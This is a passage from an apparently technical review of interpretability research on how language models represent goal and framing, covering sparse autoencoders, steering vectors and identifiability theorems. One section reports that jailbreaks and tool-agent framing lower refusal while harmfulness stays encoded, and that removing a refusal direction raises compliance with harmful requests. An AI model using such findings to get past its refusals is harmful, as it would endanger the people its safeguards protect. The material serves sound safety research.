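In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept prompt content more constant. They gave the models Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B multiple-choice questions in two forms, one asking for the correct option and the other for the incorrect options. Both forms have the same answer key, but they request different outputs, so the difference could also count as a change of goal.

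Gao and colleagues added a new token with no learned meaning to the end of every prompt. Its activations under the two forms of a question were mixed in early layers, clearly separate in middle layers and less distinct in late layers. They then replaced this token's activations in a range of layers with those from the other form of the same question.

The swaps corrected some wrong answers and made a smaller number of right answers wrong. Across both models and two sets of questions, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points. The overlap between the questions answered correctly under the two forms rose by 1.2 to 5.3 points. Part of the rise in overlap comes from the rise in accuracy, because overlap tends to grow with accuracy. Even if errors under the two forms were independent, GLM-4-9B's accuracy gains on the general-knowledge questions would raise the overlap from 51% to 55%.

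The new token's activations clearly affect the output, but the swap does more than transfer the form of the question. If it transferred only the form, the two accuracies would tend to switch. On the general-knowledge questions, both of GLM-4-9B's accuracies rose instead, from 66.5% to 69.2% when it was asked for the correct option and from 68.7% to 72.4% when it was asked for the incorrect ones. Each run may have benefited from information about the question itself that the model had computed under the other form.

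In control tests, setting the activations to zero or replacing them with random values disrupted the responses much more than swapping did, so the effect depends on what the activations contain. But the same swap at the last ordinary token of the prompt left responses nearly unchanged. When Gao and colleagues moved the added token to an earlier position, over 95% of the responses were incoherent or invalid. The experiment therefore shows that a model can use information about the form of a question when it is stored at an added final token, but not that the model relies on a similar representation when it processes an ordinary prompt.

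### Harmfulness and refusal

A related question in work on refusals is whether models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A request's harmfulness depends mostly on its goal, but its framing can also affect whether the model refuses. If the two representations are separate, changing the framing could change the response without changing how the model represents the goal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that chat models add. Harmful requests that a model had mistakenly accepted clustered with other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but with other accepted requests at the end of the prompt. Topic could explain some of the clustering at the end of the instruction, because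 harmful and harmless requests tend to concern different subjects.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the two representations causally, using a harmfulness direction computed from the first position and a refusal direction computed from the second. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish them. They therefore appended a question that asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

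On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The authors replied that the refusal direction mostly makes words associated with refusal more likely, and that "No" can be one of them. This weakens the half of the test that concerns the refusal direction, which might have left the model's assessment of harm unchanged or might only have made the word "No" more likely. The result for the harmfulness direction is stronger, because "Certainly" is the opposite of a typical refusal.

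Zhao and colleagues found that for some jailbreaks, the refusal signal fell while the harmfulness signal remained large. When they used the harmfulness signal to detect persuasive jailbreak prompts given to Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. A property of the goal was therefore enough to detect many of these jailbreaks, whereas FrameShield is based on the assumption that jailbreaks can be detected from their framing.

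*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in a multilingual model. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests was almost perpendicular to the change in activations that accompanies a refusal, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. Because angles depend on the choice of coordinates, this result alone does not show whether the model can change one signal independently of the other.

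In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same harmful requests as ordinary conversation and as tasks for an agent with software tools. Providing the tools and telling the model to act lowered refusal rates by 16 to 84 percentage points, whereas a system prompt that encouraged tool use, without any tools present, changed them by between −2 and +8 points. Harmfulness remained easy to decode from the models' activations, but at the same measured level of harmfulness, models were much less likely to refuse when they had tools.

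This resembles the decision formula that Farzam and colleagues proposed, in which the task stays the same but its context changes how much the penalties count. The resemblance is partial because tools change what a model can do as well as how the request looks. The system prompt alone is closer to a change of framing, and it had little effect.

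## Can sparse differences recover many factors at once?

ReDAct has one output for each factor, so a researcher has to choose the factors before training it. Sparse autoencoders avoid this choice. They search for thousands of concepts at once, without labels, on the assumption that any one text involves only a few of them.

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns an activation into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each number by its own direction and adds the results to rebuild the activation. Each direction should stand for one concept, and researchers call the set of directions a dictionary.

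### Good reconstructions from the wrong concepts

An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input accurately, which it can do using the wrong concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four architectures on synthetic data with known features. Three explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. On activations from real language models, baselines with frozen random parts did as well as fully trained autoencoders on reconstruction, interpretability, probing and editing.

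*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a sparse autoencoder fails to recover the true features. Three features share two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), because the second and third features mostly cancel. An autoencoder with the lowest possible loss outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It rebuilds the activation exactly, but it shrinks the strongest feature and misses the third. No method could do better from this activation alone, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation. Cui and colleagues prove that recovery becomes exact when features are so rare that two or more are almost never active at once.

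Even the right dictionary may not determine which concepts are active. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different units on the same inputs.

### When ordinary sparse autoencoders do work

Several recent theorems give conditions for recovery. The theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) limits how many features one text can contain and requires at least as many texts as features, but the number of features can be unknown. Nelson and colleagues prove that two training runs find nearly the same dictionary and the same active units if

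- both reconstruct the activations almost perfectly,
- directions that are active in the same text, or in any two texts, are close to orthogonal,
- no two concepts always occur together, and
- the strengths of the active concepts vary continuously.

Agreement between two runs doesn't prove that they recovered the true factors, because both can learn the same mixture. But if they disagree, at least one is wrong. Nelson and colleagues measured agreement on a small model, Pythia-160M, with 40 active units per token. Their overlap scores imply that two runs of a standard autoencoder shared about 23 of the 40. Allowing units to take negative values raised this to about 31. The version with the best reconstruction had the lowest overlap, so lower reconstruction error did not make the concepts more reliable.

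Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that activations are sparse sums of "atomic" features, and prove that an autoencoder too small to hold all of them still finds the most common ones if its sparsity is set correctly. Many features of a small autoencoder should therefore reappear in every larger one. They tested this on two models that embed whole texts. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with about 4,000 units had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 units. Between autoencoders trained on different kinds of text, 26% to 59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

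The features' reappearance at every size is good evidence that they are not accidents of one training run. It is weaker evidence that each feature represents a single concept, because a unit representing two concepts that always occur together would also reappear. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that no autoencoder could separate two such concepts.

Sparsity can also favour the wrong dictionary for goal and framing. One possible dictionary for the four contract prompts has units for "summarise", "translate", "plain" and "story", and activates two of them for each prompt. Another has one unit for each prompt and activates only that unit. Both have four units and rebuild the activations perfectly, but the second is sparser. The theorem by Peng and colleagues excludes this case by requiring that feature strengths vary freely, so that one fixed combination cannot replace two features. Goals and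 framings that are either present or absent do not meet this requirement. In a grid of ten goals and ten framings, a dictionary of combinations needs 100 units instead of 20, but an autoencoder with thousands of units has enough for either.

### Sparse shift autoencoders

Joshi and colleagues avoid this problem in their sparse shift autoencoder by applying sparsity to differences between activations. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, an activation is h = Ac, where c lists the values of all concepts and each column of A is the direction of one concept. For a pair of texts,

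h̃ − h = A(c̃ − c)

A language model may represent far more concepts than an activation has entries, in which case the matrix A that maps concepts to activations cannot be inverted. Subtracting one text's activation from another's removes the contribution of every concept that has the same value in both texts. The differences therefore depend only on the concepts that change somewhere in the data, and there may be few enough of these to recover.

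Writing δ for the difference, the encoder and decoder are

r(δ) = W_e(δ − b_d) + b_e and q(s) = W_d s + b_d

where the matrices W and the constants b are learned. Training minimises the average squared distance between δ and q(r(δ)), while keeping the average number of nonzero entries in r(δ) at or below a limit β. Each column of W_d is then a candidate steering vector. Nobody has to say which concepts changed in a pair, or how many.

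The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

1. Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
2. Different changes in the varying concepts cause different changes in the activation. There can therefore be no more varying concepts than activation entries.
3. The changes span every direction, so that no concept's change is always the same weighted sum of the others' changes.
4. For each concept, the pairs that keep it fixed include changes to every other concept. When several concepts change together, the sizes of their changes have a continuous joint distribution.

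Proposition 1 uses the first three assumptions but not sparsity. Let A_V contain the columns of A for the varying concepts. A decoder equal to A_V can reconstruct every difference exactly, so any optimal solution must have zero error. Since the differences span every direction, such a solution must reproduce all of A_V, so its decoder is A_V L for some invertible matrix L. This recovers A_V only up to a linear map, which is not enough for steering because each column of A_V L can mix the concepts and change them all at once.

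Proposition 2 adds the fourth assumption and sets β to the true average number of changed concepts. Under these conditions, L can only reorder and rescale the columns. The proof counts how often each learned entry is nonzero. An entry that responds to several concepts is nonzero whenever any of them changes, because exact cancellation has probability zero. Since L is invertible, each learned entry can be matched to a different true concept that affects it, so the entry is nonzero at least as often as that concept changes. If it also responds to a second concept, it is nonzero in pairs that change the second but not the first. The fourth assumption guarantees such pairs exist, so the average number of nonzero entries would exceed β.

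### Sparsity with two factors

Let Δg be the change in goal and Δf the change in framing, and compare the true factors with a mixed basis whose entries are Δg − Δf and Δg + Δf:

| What the pair changes | True factors | Active entries | Mixed basis | Active entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | (Δg, 0) | 1 | (Δg, Δg) | 2 |
| Framing only | (0, Δf) | 1 | (−Δf, Δf) | 2 |
| Both | (Δg, Δf) | 2 | (Δg − Δf, Δg + Δf) | 2 |

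If some pairs change only the goal and the rest change only the framing, the mixed basis raises the average number of active entries from 1 to 2, so the constraint with β = 1 rules it out. If goal and framing always change together, both bases average 2 active entries, and sparsity does not distinguish them.

Sparsity can separate goal from framing only if some pairs change just the goal and others change just the framing. Suppose some pairs change only the goal and the rest change both factors. Replacing the entry Δg with Δg + Δf then leaves the differences equally sparse, because the new entry is nonzero in exactly the same pairs. The decoder can still reconstruct the differences if its second column becomes the framing direction minus the goal direction. Using that column to make a prompt more story-like would also push the goal in the wrong direction.

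With two factors, the fourth assumption therefore requires both same-goal pairs and same-framing pairs, which ReDAct also uses. The sparse shift autoencoder does not need the pairs to be labeled, but someone still has to produce them. Its advantage grows with the number of factors. With goal, framing and language, each pair can change two factors, as long as all three combinations occur. If these are equally common, adding Δf to the goal entry raises the average number of active entries from 2 to 2.33, so the mixture is still less sparse and is rejected.

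### Discrete goals

The continuity condition fails for a finite list of goals, just as it did for the contrastive theorems. If goal and framing each have the values 1 and −1, every change is 2 or −2. When a pair changes both factors, one entry of the mixed basis is exactly zero, so the mixed basis has one active entry where the true factors have two. Suppose a share p of the pairs change both factors and the rest change one. The true factors then have an average of 1 + p active entries and the mixed basis has 2 − p, so the mixed basis is sparser on average if p is above one half.

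Two of the six pairs of contract prompts change both factors, so pairing these prompts at random would still favour the true factors. If every pair changes a single two-valued factor, the difficulty disappears because there is no second change to cancel the first. The proof then works, although the continuity assumption as stated does not hold.

Another ambiguity arises when there are more than two possible goals. Three goals need two entries, for example "translate instead of summarise" and "write code instead of summarise". Switching between translation and code then activates both. If switches between each pair of goals are equally common, taking translation as the baseline instead of summarising gives different entries with the same average sparsity, so sparsity cannot determine the baseline. The individual directions within the goal part are therefore not unique, though this is harmless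 for someone who only wants to separate the goal from the framing.

Training also replaces the number of nonzero entries with the sum of their absolute values, which is easier to optimise. Joshi and colleagues rescale each decoder column to length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the sum by making the columns longer. Leaving aside the constant b_d, the sum is then at least the length of δ, and equals it only if a single column reconstructs δ by itself. For pairs that change one factor, the sum therefore also favours the true factor.

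### What the autoencoder recovered

Joshi and colleagues trained sparse shift autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared them with GemmaScope, a published collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders, and with supervised linear probes. The scores are mean correlation coefficients (MCC):

| What varies | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
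| Gender and language | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| English to French or German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Gender in biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The first three data sets contain 100 to 200 pairs of single words, such as "Engineer" and "Ingenieur". The clearest gain comes from the pairs that switch English to either French or German, two changes that Joshi and colleagues describe as correlated concepts. Each pair involves only one of these changes, which is close to ideal for the method.

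The gains are smaller on full sentences, and almost zero for refusal. The supervised probes show that Gemma's activations contain much more information about refusal and sycophancy than any single autoencoder entry captures. One likely reason is that longer texts differ in many ways besides the labelled concept. Even these scores should be compared with what noise would produce. For 150 pairs and 2,304 outputs, the number of entries in Gemma's activations, the noise formula discussed earlier gives an MCC of about 0.32.

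The sparse shift autoencoder's advantage on correlated concepts was much smaller for Pythia-70M. It scored 0.71 and a published ordinary autoencoder scored 0.70, although three ordinary autoencoders that Joshi and colleagues trained themselves scored only 0.52 to 0.55. On sycophancy, the published autoencoder scored 0.49, compared with 0.43 for the sparse shift autoencoder.

Steering experiments give the method some further support. Joshi and colleagues learned a direction from English to French using words for occupations, then applied it to words for household objects. The direction brought activations closer to those of the French words than directions from ordinary autoencoders did. Those other directions were no better than simple baselines.

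### The last layer and the number of concepts

All the results in the table come from the last layer, where the theoretical case for linear concepts is strongest. This layer is an awkward place to look for goal and framing because the next step turns its activation into a prediction of the next word. A direction found there may represent how the answer continues rather than what the prompt asked for. One published example is consistent with this concern. When Joshi and colleagues applied a gender direction at high strength to a sentence about a chief executive walking into a boardroom, the model continued after "and" with "herself in a glass cage", putting a female pronoun where it was ungrammatical. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering around layers 13 to 15 worked almost as well as at the last layer.

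The propositions assume that the autoencoder has exactly as many entries as there are varying concepts, but nobody knows that number for real prompts. When Joshi and colleagues used too many entries, MCC fell from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76 on the word pairs, and from 0.93 to 0.69 on truthfulness, yet the steered activations came closer to their targets. These results could both occur if the extra entries split one concept among them, since splitting lowers MCC even when no concepts are mixed. They do not establish whether the fall reflects splitting or mixing. This matters to users, who can add up the pieces of a split goal but need further data to remove the framing from a mixed one.

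### Taking a steering vector apart

A difference-in-means vector can combine several concepts, as the confounded goal vector did. To find these concepts, Hiramatsu and colleagues use a method called Steering Vector Dissection. They train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between activations from one data set and their nearest neighbours in another. The autoencoder has only 16 units, of which about four are active at a time, and it combines its directions with positive weights only.

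Language models then interpret the 16 directions and discard most of them:

1. The experimenters steer the model with each direction, and GPT-5.4 compares the answers with ordinary ones and describes what changed.
2. Smaller judges decide whether the description is relevant to the first data set, and score new steered answers from 0 to 2 for how well they fit it.
3. For directions that are relevant and average more than 1, a panel of judges votes on which represent distinct concepts. A direction needs a majority to survive.

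Between two and seven directions survived at each of two depths in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When medical questions were compared with general instructions, the surviving directions included cell signalling, clinical treatment, and a tendency to present topics in terms of research studies. The last resembles a framing, but of the answer rather than the prompt.

Hiramatsu and colleagues measured consistency by having a judge name the main concept that steering added to each of 128 answers, then computing how similar these names were. The surviving directions had a higher average similarity than the difference in means in seven of eight settings, for example 0.33 against 0.21 for medical text in a later layer of Qwen2.5-7B. In the eighth setting, the difference in means was narrowly about cyberattacks and scored 0.50, against 0.44 for the surviving directions. As this exception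 illustrates, a vector scores well if it makes every answer mention the same subject, whether or not that subject is a single factor in the model.

Selection by judges explains part of the gain. Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the same filter to randomly chosen differences, and the ones that passed also beat the difference in means. In most settings, though, they were fewer and less consistent than the autoencoder's directions.

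A second experiment is more informative because it tests a prediction. A vector from safe to unsafe conversations should make a model more willing to answer harmful requests, but it did not in three of four settings. The autoencoder had found components of this vector that represent rejecting a request. When Hiramatsu and colleagues removed one of them, the score on a benchmark of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.06 to 0.35 in the middle of Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.01 to 0.08 in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, but hardly changed in later layers. A plausible explanation is that unsafe conversations contain more requests that the model is inclined to refuse, so the average difference mixes unsafe content with refusal.

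Hiramatsu and colleagues acknowledge that they use "disentangle" in a weaker sense than identifiability research does. They mean finding directions that have consistent, interpretable and distinguishable effects on the output. They do not claim that the directions are orthogonal or prove that another run would find the same ones. Nearest-neighbour matching also does not control which factors change together, so the fourth assumption of the sparse shift autoencoder is not guaranteed to hold.

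### Using behaviour instead of pairs

The model's behaviour can also supply the missing information, as pairs do. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) sort prompts by how the model responds and look for the concepts that separate the groups. In their example, a model reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually says yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants the answer depends on gender. The four resulting groups are people in high-earning jobs, people in low-earning jobs, and men and women in jobs between the two.

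The method assumes that, for each concept, there is some pair of groups where changing that concept alone is enough to move an example from one group to the other. For example, changing the gender is enough to move between the two middle groups, and changing the occupation is enough to move from the high group to the low group. Training a log-linear classifier to predict the group recovers the concepts up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). The method then uses a second loss to find examples from two groups whose representations differ in only one entry, which leaves only the order and scale of the concepts undetermined.

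Goyal and colleagues tested this on real biographies with simulated responses. Using activations from Llama-3.1-8B, their method had a DCI disentanglement score of 0.86, compared with 0.05 for a network trained without the second loss. Ordinary sparse autoencoders scored at most 0.76, even when the true labels were used to select the most predictive unit for each concept. The simulated responses were designed to follow the method's assumption, so these results show how well the method works when that assumption is true.

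In a test on real refusals, the method arranged harmful prompts, harmless prompts and prompts that only seem harmful along two axes, which Goyal and colleagues interpret as harmfulness and topic. The arrangement is weak evidence that the method recovered these factors, because there are no true values to check it against and the second loss directly rewards alignment with the axes.

Goal and framing could produce the same four groups as the salary example if a model always refuses some goals, never refuses others, and refuses borderline ones only when they come as plain requests. But a framing that never changes the response would not affect the groups, so the method could not find it.

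### Using filtered data sets

Rajendran and colleagues' method requires neither pairs nor behaviour. They define a concept as a direction a in an underlying space. A text has value b of the concept if its representation z in that space satisfies ⟨a, z⟩ = b, where ⟨a, z⟩ is the inner product. The representations of all texts with the same value fill a flat subspace, and a different value gives a parallel one. The function that turns z into data can be any smooth, invertible function, so activations need not be linear in the concepts.

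The data consist of one unfiltered set and several filtered sets, each selected, with some noise, for particular values of one or more concepts. Recovering n concepts typically takes n + 2 sets, however many other variables the texts have. Recovering five concepts in a 1,000-dimensional space therefore takes about seven sets, whereas earlier theorems required about 1,000. For every two concepts, some set must be filtered for the first but not the second. The value of each concept is then identifiable up to order, scale and a constant shift.

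If goal and framing are each a single scale, such as how strongly a prompt asks for a summary and how story-like it is, separating them would require four sets of prompts. One set is unfiltered, one contains strong requests for a summary, one contains very story-like prompts, and one contains prompts with moderate values of both.

The theorem tolerates correlations that spoil a difference in means. Let t = ⟨a, z⟩ be the value of the concept, b the value selected for, and σ² the variance of the noise. The log of the ratio between the filtered and unfiltered densities is

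−t²/(2σ²) + bt/σ² + constant

This expression depends only on t. If stories in the unfiltered set tend to be longer, they are also longer in the filtered set, but length is related to the ratio only through its link with t. A network that learns to tell the two sets apart can therefore recover the concept without the correlated length. In simulations with two to four concepts in spaces of three to eight dimensions, Rajendran and colleagues obtained an R² of 0.94 to 0.99 and an MCC of 0.86 to 0.98.

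Their experiment with a real language model assumes that the model already represents truthfulness linearly, so it does not test the theorem. The experiment weights each steering vector by how similar its training sentence is to the current one. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, this weighting raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for an ordinary average, but it also changed the model's other predictions more than the average did.

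For prompts, the hard requirement is that the filter respond only to the concept. If a classifier selects story prompts partly by their length, length becomes part of the selected concept, and under the theorem we then recover framing combined with length instead of framing alone.

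## Does a model's behaviour show which direction carries a factor?

Researchers often name a direction after its effect. If adding a vector makes a model write more stories, they call it the framing direction. The name is justified only if no other direction explains the same behaviour equally well.

At its last step, a language model compares the final activation for the prompt, f(x), with a learned output vector g(y) for each token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), so the outputs depend on the activations only through these inner products. Now take any invertible matrix M, replace every f(x) with Mf(x), and replace every g(y) with the inverse transpose of M times g(y). The two changes cancel:

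(Mf)ᵀ(M⁻ᵀg) = fᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀg = fᵀg

Every probability stays the same if activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix M and output vectors by the transpose of its inverse, because their inner products don't change. For example, with M = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], an activation (x, y) becomes (x + y, y) and an output vector (x, y) becomes (x, y − x). The activation (2, 1) and output vector (1, 3) have an inner product of 5, and so do the vectors they become, (3, 1) and (1, 2).

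With the same M as in the earlier example, perpendicular goal and framing directions end up 45 degrees apart, but the model's behaviour does not change. For any two directions that are not parallel, some M also makes them perpendicular. The training objective depends only on the model's output probabilities, and Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that it does not determine an inner product. Researchers can train a separate network to output orthogonal vectors, as with ReDAct, but they are then imposing the orthogonality themselves.

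### What equal behaviour does determine

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that this is the only ambiguity under one condition. Under that condition, if two models give the same probabilities for every prompt, their final activations are related by f′(x) = Af(x), where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for all prompts.

The proof is short. For two tokens, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is

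(g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x)

because the normalising sum cancels. Models with equal probabilities have equal ratios. If activations have d entries, take d pairs of tokens and write their difference vectors as the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x), and multiplying by the inverse of L′ᵀ gives the result.

The inverse exists only if the d difference vectors are linearly independent, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This condition requires at least d + 1 tokens. Llama 3 has more than enough, with about 128,000 tokens and 4,096 entries per activation.

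The theorem implies that a model's behaviour determines whether the interaction between goal and framing is zero, but not its relative size. If turning a plain request into a story changes the final activation by the same vector for summaries and translations, the interaction is zero, and it stays zero after multiplying everything by A. In the contract example, the interaction accounted for 22% of the combined squared length of the three effects. Tripling the first coordinate reduces this to 7% without changing any output. Percentages like those Shu reports for colours therefore depend on the choice of coordinates as well as the model.

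*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and allows the two models' activations to have different numbers of entries. Then only the part of an activation that affects its inner products with the output vectors has to match. For example, if activations have three entries and every output vector is zero in the third, the activation's third entry can vary with the prompt in any way, including nonlinearly.

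"All or None: Identifiable Linear Properties of Next-Token Predictors in Language Modeling" proves that some linear properties hold either in all models with the same outputs or in none, provided that the directions involved lie in the part of activation space that affects the outputs. One such property concerns a question added to the end of a prompt, such as "Is this request part of a story?" If a linear probe on a model's activation for the prompt alone predicts the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would give after the question, then every model with the same outputs has such a probe.

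Parallel directions are less certain to carry over between equivalent models. The difference between the output vectors for "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to that for "lucky" and "luckiest" in one model, but in an equivalent model the two need to be parallel only within the part of the space that affects predictions. Parallel directions are more common in real models than this guarantees, so Marconato and colleagues suspect that something else about training or architecture makes them more likely.

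### Nearly equal behaviour

Two separately trained models never have exactly the same probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the theorem can fail completely when the probabilities are only close. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which training in effect minimises. For any KL divergence above zero, however small, two models can be at least that close without their activations being linearly related.

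Their construction works for the four contract prompts. Suppose each prompt has its own correct first word, and two models have these final activations:

| Prompt | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Summary in a story | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Plain translation | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Translation in a story | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

Suppose that in each model, the output vector of a prompt's correct word has length 10 and points in the same direction as the prompt's activation. The correct word's inner product with the activation is then 10, two wrong words have 0, and the third has −10. Both models give the correct word a probability of 99.99%. Their predictions differ only in which wrong word is least likely, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.0005.

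Yet the first model has a perfect goal direction and no interaction. In the second, the average activations for the two goals are identical, and no linear probe can separate summaries from translations. Users would probably never notice a difference between the models, but someone who found the goal direction in the first would be wrong to expect it in the second.

Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers that performed about equally well, but some had very different representations, apparently for a similar reason. In simulations, wider networks had more similar representations, so large models may be less prone to this problem.

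A stricter measure of closeness avoids it. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the models' logits directly and prove that a small distance does imply nearly linearly related activations. In the example above, the logit distance is about 14, so it exposes the difference that the KL divergence hides. The KL divergence does limit the logit distance if no token's probability falls below some value τ:

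(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)²/τ) · (KL divergence)

With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000 and the factor is over 23 million, so the limit is useless in practice. This matters for distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. In experiments on images, small models trained to match the large model's logits preserved its linearly readable concepts better than those trained to minimise the KL divergence.

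### Does it help that the weights are known?

Researchers studying a frozen model are not free to change its coordinates. The weights are known, so f is known, and replacing f with Mf would mean using different weights. A difference in means or the angle between two probes therefore has a definite value for a given model.

Yao and colleagues accept this but point out that it narrows the conclusion. If an angle can change while the outputs stay the same, it describes only one set of weights and the training that produced them. A more general claim needs evidence that the angle is stable across training runs, which they note researchers rarely provide.

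Where one measures the angle also matters. An attention head compares queries with keys by taking inner products. Multiplying all its queries by an invertible matrix and all its keys by the inverse transpose can change the cosine between two keys but leaves every query-key inner product unchanged, so that cosine reveals little about what the head computes. This transformation does not alter the residual stream, where researchers usually look for goal and framing.

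Knowing the coordinates also does not guarantee that ordinary angles between directions are meaningful, though there is some reason to think they can be. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost orthogonal, even though the training objective does not require it.

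### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues propose choosing an inner product based on what the concepts mean. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and language are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Switching from English to French and switching from English to Russian are not causally separable, because the same word cannot be switched to both languages at once. A causal inner product makes causally separable concepts orthogonal.

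To find one, they assume that for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept is uncorrelated with the value of any separable concept. This leads to

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(g)⁻¹ v

where Cov(g) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. If someone rewrites all output vectors in other coordinates, the covariance changes to match and the inner product keeps its value.

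Suppose the vocabulary has only the four royal words, with "king" at −a − b, "queen" at a − b, "roi" at −a + b and "reine" at a + b, where a = (1, 0) represents gender and b = (1, 1) represents language. The ordinary cosine between a and b is 0.71. The covariance matrix Cov(g) is [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and its inverse is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], so aᵀ Cov(g)⁻¹ b = 0 and the two concepts are orthogonal under this inner product, as intended. As with averages of activations, this result depends on balance, here in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary did not include "reine", the result would not be zero.

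Park and colleagues used pairs of words to test 27 concepts in Llama-2-7B, such as verb tense, gender and language. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product, and the exceptions were mainly related concepts, such as different verb forms. They also used the inner product to convert the direction from male to female words into a steering vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations after "Long live the" made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the odds of "King" relative to "king".

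The near-orthogonality may be weak evidence, because even two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of only 0.016. A later paper, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argues that the orthogonality found when this work was extended to categories and hierarchies is trivially true in high-dimensional spaces.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the covariance matrix helps to carry a concept's direction from one language to another, using 17 models and four language pairs. As a control, they built fake covariance matrices with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. The real matrices improved on a simpler alignment in 50.3% of cases and the fake ones in 51.0%. The real eigenvectors therefore gave no measurable benefit for this task, although the test does not show whether they matter within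 one language.

The causal inner product also leaves d numbers free, because making all separable concepts orthogonal does not fix their relative lengths. Park and colleagues choose these numbers to keep the formula simple, and they acknowledge having no principle that favours this choice. They also study only the last layer and the output vectors, whereas most work on goal and framing uses middle layers.

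The inner product does not show which direction represents a concept. In the royal example, a + b and a − b are also orthogonal. Adding a + b to "king" gives "reine", and adding a − b to "roi" gives "queen", so each changes both gender and language. Only the labelled pairs of words identify a as gender and b as language. For goal and framing, that information has to come from the prompts.

### Many steering vectors for one effect

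The direction is also ambiguous even within a single frozen model. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect on the outputs.

Adding αv to an activation, where α is a small number, changes the logits by approximately αJv, where the Jacobian J is the matrix that gives the effect of each activation entry on each logit. The null space of J is the set of vectors n for which Jn = 0. For any such n, J(v + n) = Jv, so adding αv or α(v + n) has approximately the same effect on the logits. For example, if the logits depend on only the first two of three entries, any number can be added to the third without changing the logits.

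Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, steering at a middle layer. For each of five traits, including formality and truthfulness, they computed v as a difference in means over 50 pairs of prompts. They then added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to v and had classifiers score the answers to 100 new prompts.

Cohen's d is the difference in average scores divided by the standard deviation, and values below 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible. It averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen when steering with a random vector was compared to steering without it, using ten random vectors per trait.

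In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared v with the first principal component of the activations for the same prompts. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, which puts them about 123 degrees apart. Yet their measured effects differed by a Cohen's d of only 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that behaviour alone cannot justify saying that a steering vector represents a concept.

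### Do the tests support the null-space argument?

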